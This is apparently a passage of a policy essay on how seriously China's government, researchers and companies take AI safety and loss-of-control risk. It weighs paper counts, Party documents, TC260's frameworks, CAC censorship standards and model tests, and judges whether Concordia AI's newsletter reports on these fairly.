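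This minority has more influence than its size suggests. According to Sheehan, Chinese officials consult professors on AI policy more than they consult company executives. Gao once led a study session on AI for the Politburo, the Party's top decision-making body.

Company leaders seem less alarmed. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026), a LessWrong forum post, gives the impression that Chinese AI companies now expect AI as capable as humans but not far more capable. People who expect progress to level off near human ability have less reason to worry about loss of control. Zhipu (Z.AI) wants its next model to be "fully self-training", and Tencent's chief AI scientist calls AI improving itself "a very plain idea".

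Concordia AI's counts of research papers suggest that interest is growing. In its 2024 report, Concordia AI found that Chinese researchers' monthly output of frontier safety papers had risen from about six to nearly 15. EconoTimes' *China's AI Safety Output Rises, but Independent Funding Remains Unclear* (2026) gives Concordia AI's later figures, about 36 in June 2025 and 57 in April 2026. The 2024 report excluded most security work, so ordinary cybersecurity research shouldn't account for much of the rise.

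Still, the later figures are for single months, and researchers tend to post more papers around conference deadlines. AI research in China was growing generally, so safety's share of it may have risen much less. Deciding which papers count also takes judgment, and Concordia AI wants the field to grow. The counts can't measure quality or show what researchers fear, since people also choose topics because they are fashionable or easy to publish. Most of the research groups are at universities, so the counts are poor evidence about how companies build their models. Sheehan noticed the same pattern in 2024, when China's leading AI companies published relatively little safety work.

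### What the leaders want

In July 2024 the Party's leaders called for a system to supervise AI safety. They did so in the decision of the Third Plenum, a meeting that sets economic and social policy for about five years. The Chinese word for safety, *anquan*, can also mean security, so Sheehan checked where the clause appeared in the decision. The leaders had listed it among threats to public safety, after food and drug safety and biosecurity, and had covered AI-generated content in a separate section. He concluded that the clause was not about censoring chatbots.

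Its subject is less clear. An official explainer mentioned jobs, privacy and international relations. An article in the *People's Daily*, the Party's newspaper, came closer to Western concerns and called for research on "frontier safety technology". But according to Singer and colleagues, an official from Jiangsu province wrote it, so it is weaker evidence of the leadership's view than readers might assume from the newspaper's name.

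The leaders also have diplomatic reasons to talk about safety. Sheehan points out that China could have signed the declaration at the 2023 summit simply to stay part of international discussions. CnAISDA fits this explanation well. In June 2025, Singer and colleagues found no sign that it had its own staff or budget, and its website existed only in English. Its English name puts "safety" before "development", while its Chinese name reverses the order. Singer and colleagues concluded that the government probably backed it mainly to take part in global discussions, whatever its founders believed.

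That explanation doesn't cover everything China's leaders have said at home. In April 2025 the Politburo held a study session on AI, only its second on the subject. The official summary mentioned "unprecedented risks and challenges" and called for technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response.

In an essay on 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for slower development of the most advanced models. He also asked Washington to tighten export controls on chips and to stop Chinese companies from training their models on the outputs of American ones. On 14 September, the Chinese state gave two rather different impressions. One came from a foreign ministry spokesman, who dismissed the essay as fearmongering.

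That same Monday in Jinan, at the opening of China's cybersecurity week, the government issued a new version of TC260's safety framework, as China Daily reported in *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026). TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) says in its preface that AI is already starting to improve itself at an accelerating pace, and that people should watch for the possibility that its speed and direction will escape human foresight and control. One of the five governing principles is to prevent loss of control. However, the opening principles also make AI development the "first priority", in the same sentence that gives development and safety equal weight.

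Zhuang and Sheehan (2026) offer a way to reconcile the two in *What Does China Think About an AI Slowdown?*. They found that Chinese officials and state media had mostly attacked what Amodei wrote about China and had barely discussed slowing down. The ABC News headline *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development* (2026) is also about the curbs on China. Qi (2026), in the state-run *Global Times* article *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict*, quotes experts who went further and saw both sides of the American debate as attempts to contain China.

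Zhuang and Sheehan describe the wider Chinese response as sceptical, which they say is meaningfully different from rejection. Some influential policy experts told them privately that they were increasingly worried and were interested in slowing down. Zhuang and Sheehan don't name these experts, and those who agree to talk to American researchers may be unusually open to cooperation. Even so, a government angry about export controls could reject Amodei's plan and still worry about loss of control.

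Xi Jinping visited Washington later that month and said that AI "must be kept under human control". He had endorsed almost the same principle in October 2023, so the remark showed consistency more than a change of mind. *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?*, written by Channing Lee for the American think tank SCSP (2026), reports that the two governments agreed to hold a dialogue on superintelligence and set up a channel for reporting incidents, but that neither agreed to slow anything down. Donald Trump had already said he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China agreed with him.

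In mid-November *Qiushi*, the Party's theory journal, published a warning that AI might develop goals at odds with human expectations and threaten human survival. According to jacquesthibs, Sheehan called it the strongest language on the subject in such an authoritative Chinese outlet. The article didn't call for a slowdown, and it may express only the journal's own view. But *Qiushi* is written for Party members, so the warning is unlikely to have been meant to impress foreigners.

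Chinese leaders could sincerely worry about loss of control and still refuse to slow down. CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) reports that Chinese policymakers largely see AI as powerful but governable. If so, they would prefer monitoring and emergency plans to a pause. Lim's (2026) column in Singapore's *Straits Times*, *China is ready to address AI risks, just not on US terms*, adds that Beijing wants an equal say in setting the rules. Some officials have doubted the technology itself. Jamestown Foundation's *PRC Elites Voice AI Skepticism* reports that Sun Weimin, chief engineer of the CAC, has called large models overhyped. The leadership's concern therefore looks real and growing, though leaders also have diplomatic aims and want to catch up with the United States.

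### What developers have to do

Colville's argument is strongest on the rules companies must follow. In March 2025 the CAC released standards for generative AI, which took effect that November. Developers have to filter their training data, control how they label it, and guard against 31 "main safety and security risks". Some of these risks would be familiar abroad, but the list starts with violations of "core socialist values", such as undermining national unity and social stability.

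Developers also need a bank of at least 2,000 test questions covering every type of content and every language their service supports. They must update it at least monthly. One of the bodies that drafted the standard helped write a set of sample questions marketed as a supplement. Some questions test whether a model treats advocacy of human rights as a possible threat to state power. Others present Taiwan's democratisation as a danger to national unity, or academic research and public art as possible forms of extremism.

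Companies must register a model with the CAC and meet its standards before they can legally launch it in China. Ten of the 17 companies that signed the voluntary safety commitments in December 2024 contributed to these standards. Colville infers that the companies understood "safety" in the commitments as it is used in the standards, with political security first.

Colville then asked three Chinese models, GLM-4.5, Qwen3-235B-A22B and DeepSeek-R1-0528, in English, to recommend exchange programmes for preserving Uyghur culture. GLM and DeepSeek named none and praised the government's efforts to protect traditional cultures. Qwen recommended some but also promoted government initiatives and national unity. When he asked GLM about Taiwan's democratisation, it replied that there was no such process.

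The trial covered only three models, too few to represent the whole industry, and Colville doesn't report how often he repeated the questions. The text of the standard is better evidence, because it applies to everyone who registers a model. But neither shows that Chinese companies and officials ignore severe risks. A government can censor chatbots and also worry that someone will use one to make a weapon. Colville himself thinks scientists and policymakers on both sides are right to talk about catastrophic risks.

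Sheehan agrees with much of this. In *How China Thinks About AI Safety* (Colville, 2024), an interview from the previous year, he said that the CAC was still "very, very hands-on with constantly testing the models" for unacceptable content. He also said that the Party had mostly used "AI safety" to mean ideological and political security, but that a second meaning, closer to the Western one, was emerging. He and Colville disagree mainly about how much weight to give that newer meaning.

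Regulators have since gone beyond political content. *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* (Sheehan, 2026) mentions labels on AI-generated content, strict rules for companion chatbots and emerging safeguards for AI agents. None of these measures requires testing for loss of control. A state-led safety benchmark from July 2026 targets concerns such as data leaks and false answers, as the *South China Morning Post* reported in *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* (Chen, 2026).

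TC260's frameworks place more emphasis on catastrophic risks, but companies don't have to follow them. Carnegie Endowment (2025) described version 2.0 as non-binding but suggested it might preview later standards or regulations. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* was more skeptical, arguing that academic debate about AI governance seemed to have little influence on policy. For the most severe risks, Chinese developers still rely mainly on guidance and voluntary commitments. Sheehan advises American officials not to take Chinese assurances about testing on trust, and to use talks to find out how much thought and work is behind them.

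### How the newsletter compares

The newsletter's editors were at least as sceptical of CnAISDA as the American researchers were. They expressed doubts about its powers and official backing in issue #19, more than two months before the Carnegie paper came out. In that paper, Singer and colleagues found CnAISDA's claim to government support credible but had similar doubts about its role. If the editors had only wanted to promote China as serious about AI safety, they could easily have presented the launch as a triumph.

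The editors were less careful with an essay by Chen Yixin, the minister of state security. In their summary in issue #20, they wrote that Chen seemed concerned about loss of control because he had repeated the slogan that technology should be "safe, reliable, and controllable". Sheehan had explained the year before that Party leaders had long used this slogan in contexts that pointed to national security and sovereign control over AI. The editors didn't mention this older meaning. Chen may well have had larger dangers in mind, since he also wrote that AI could reshape civilisation and global power, but the slogan is weak evidence of that.

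The September 2026 post list of AI Safety in China shows what the editors chose to emphasise. Brief #28 was headlined "China's AI regulator flags loss-of-control and AIxBio risks". Brief #29, published nine days after the foreign ministry's rebuke, led with what Framework 3.0 "tells us before Xi meets Trump" and put the American debate on slowing down in the subtitle. Zhuang and Sheehan, by contrast, started with the official anger and then looked for more moderate views. A reader who only skimmed the newsletter's headlines that month would have come away with a more reassuring picture of Beijing, whatever the editors wrote below them.

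But the editors do report bad news about severe risks. In issue #23 they wrote that China's revised Cybersecurity Law created no new binding obligations for AI developers and didn't directly address the use of AI for cyberattacks. They opened issue #24 by pointing out that China's arms control white paper discussed AI and dual-use chemicals but not other ways that AI could help people make weapons of mass destruction, or its use in cyberattacks. The same issue included CAICT's poor results for coding models and its fairly low ranking of loss of control. In headlines about Concordia AI's own tests, they wrote in May 2026 that safety against loss of control "stagnates" and in August that risk scores had risen severalfold.

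These findings are uncomfortable for Chinese developers and officials, but they suit an organisation that wants both groups to do more about frontier risks. Colville's evidence is a harder test of the newsletter's fairness, because it concerns what the state already does in the name of safety. Issue #21 described a set of standards, probably including the one he examined, as dealing with current harms. That is correct but mild, given that the standard's list begins with threats to socialist values. The editors also left out CAICT's finding about sensitive content in DeepSeek's reasoning.

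The simplest explanation is that the newsletter focuses on extreme risks, and censorship of chatbots is a different subject. Concordia AI also has reasons to avoid writing about censorship. It works in Beijing, where publishing a trial like Colville's could cause it trouble, and it needs good relations with Chinese laboratories and standards bodies. It also wants foreigners to cooperate with China, and reminding them of political censorship makes that harder.

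These pressures plausibly affect what the editors choose, but there is no direct evidence that anyone has told them to leave something out or that they have softened an item out of caution. Better evidence would be a case where a policy dealt with both severe risks and political control, and the editors described only the severe risks. Framework 3.0 is a good policy to check, because it comes from the standards body that works under the CAC and covers many risks besides loss of control.
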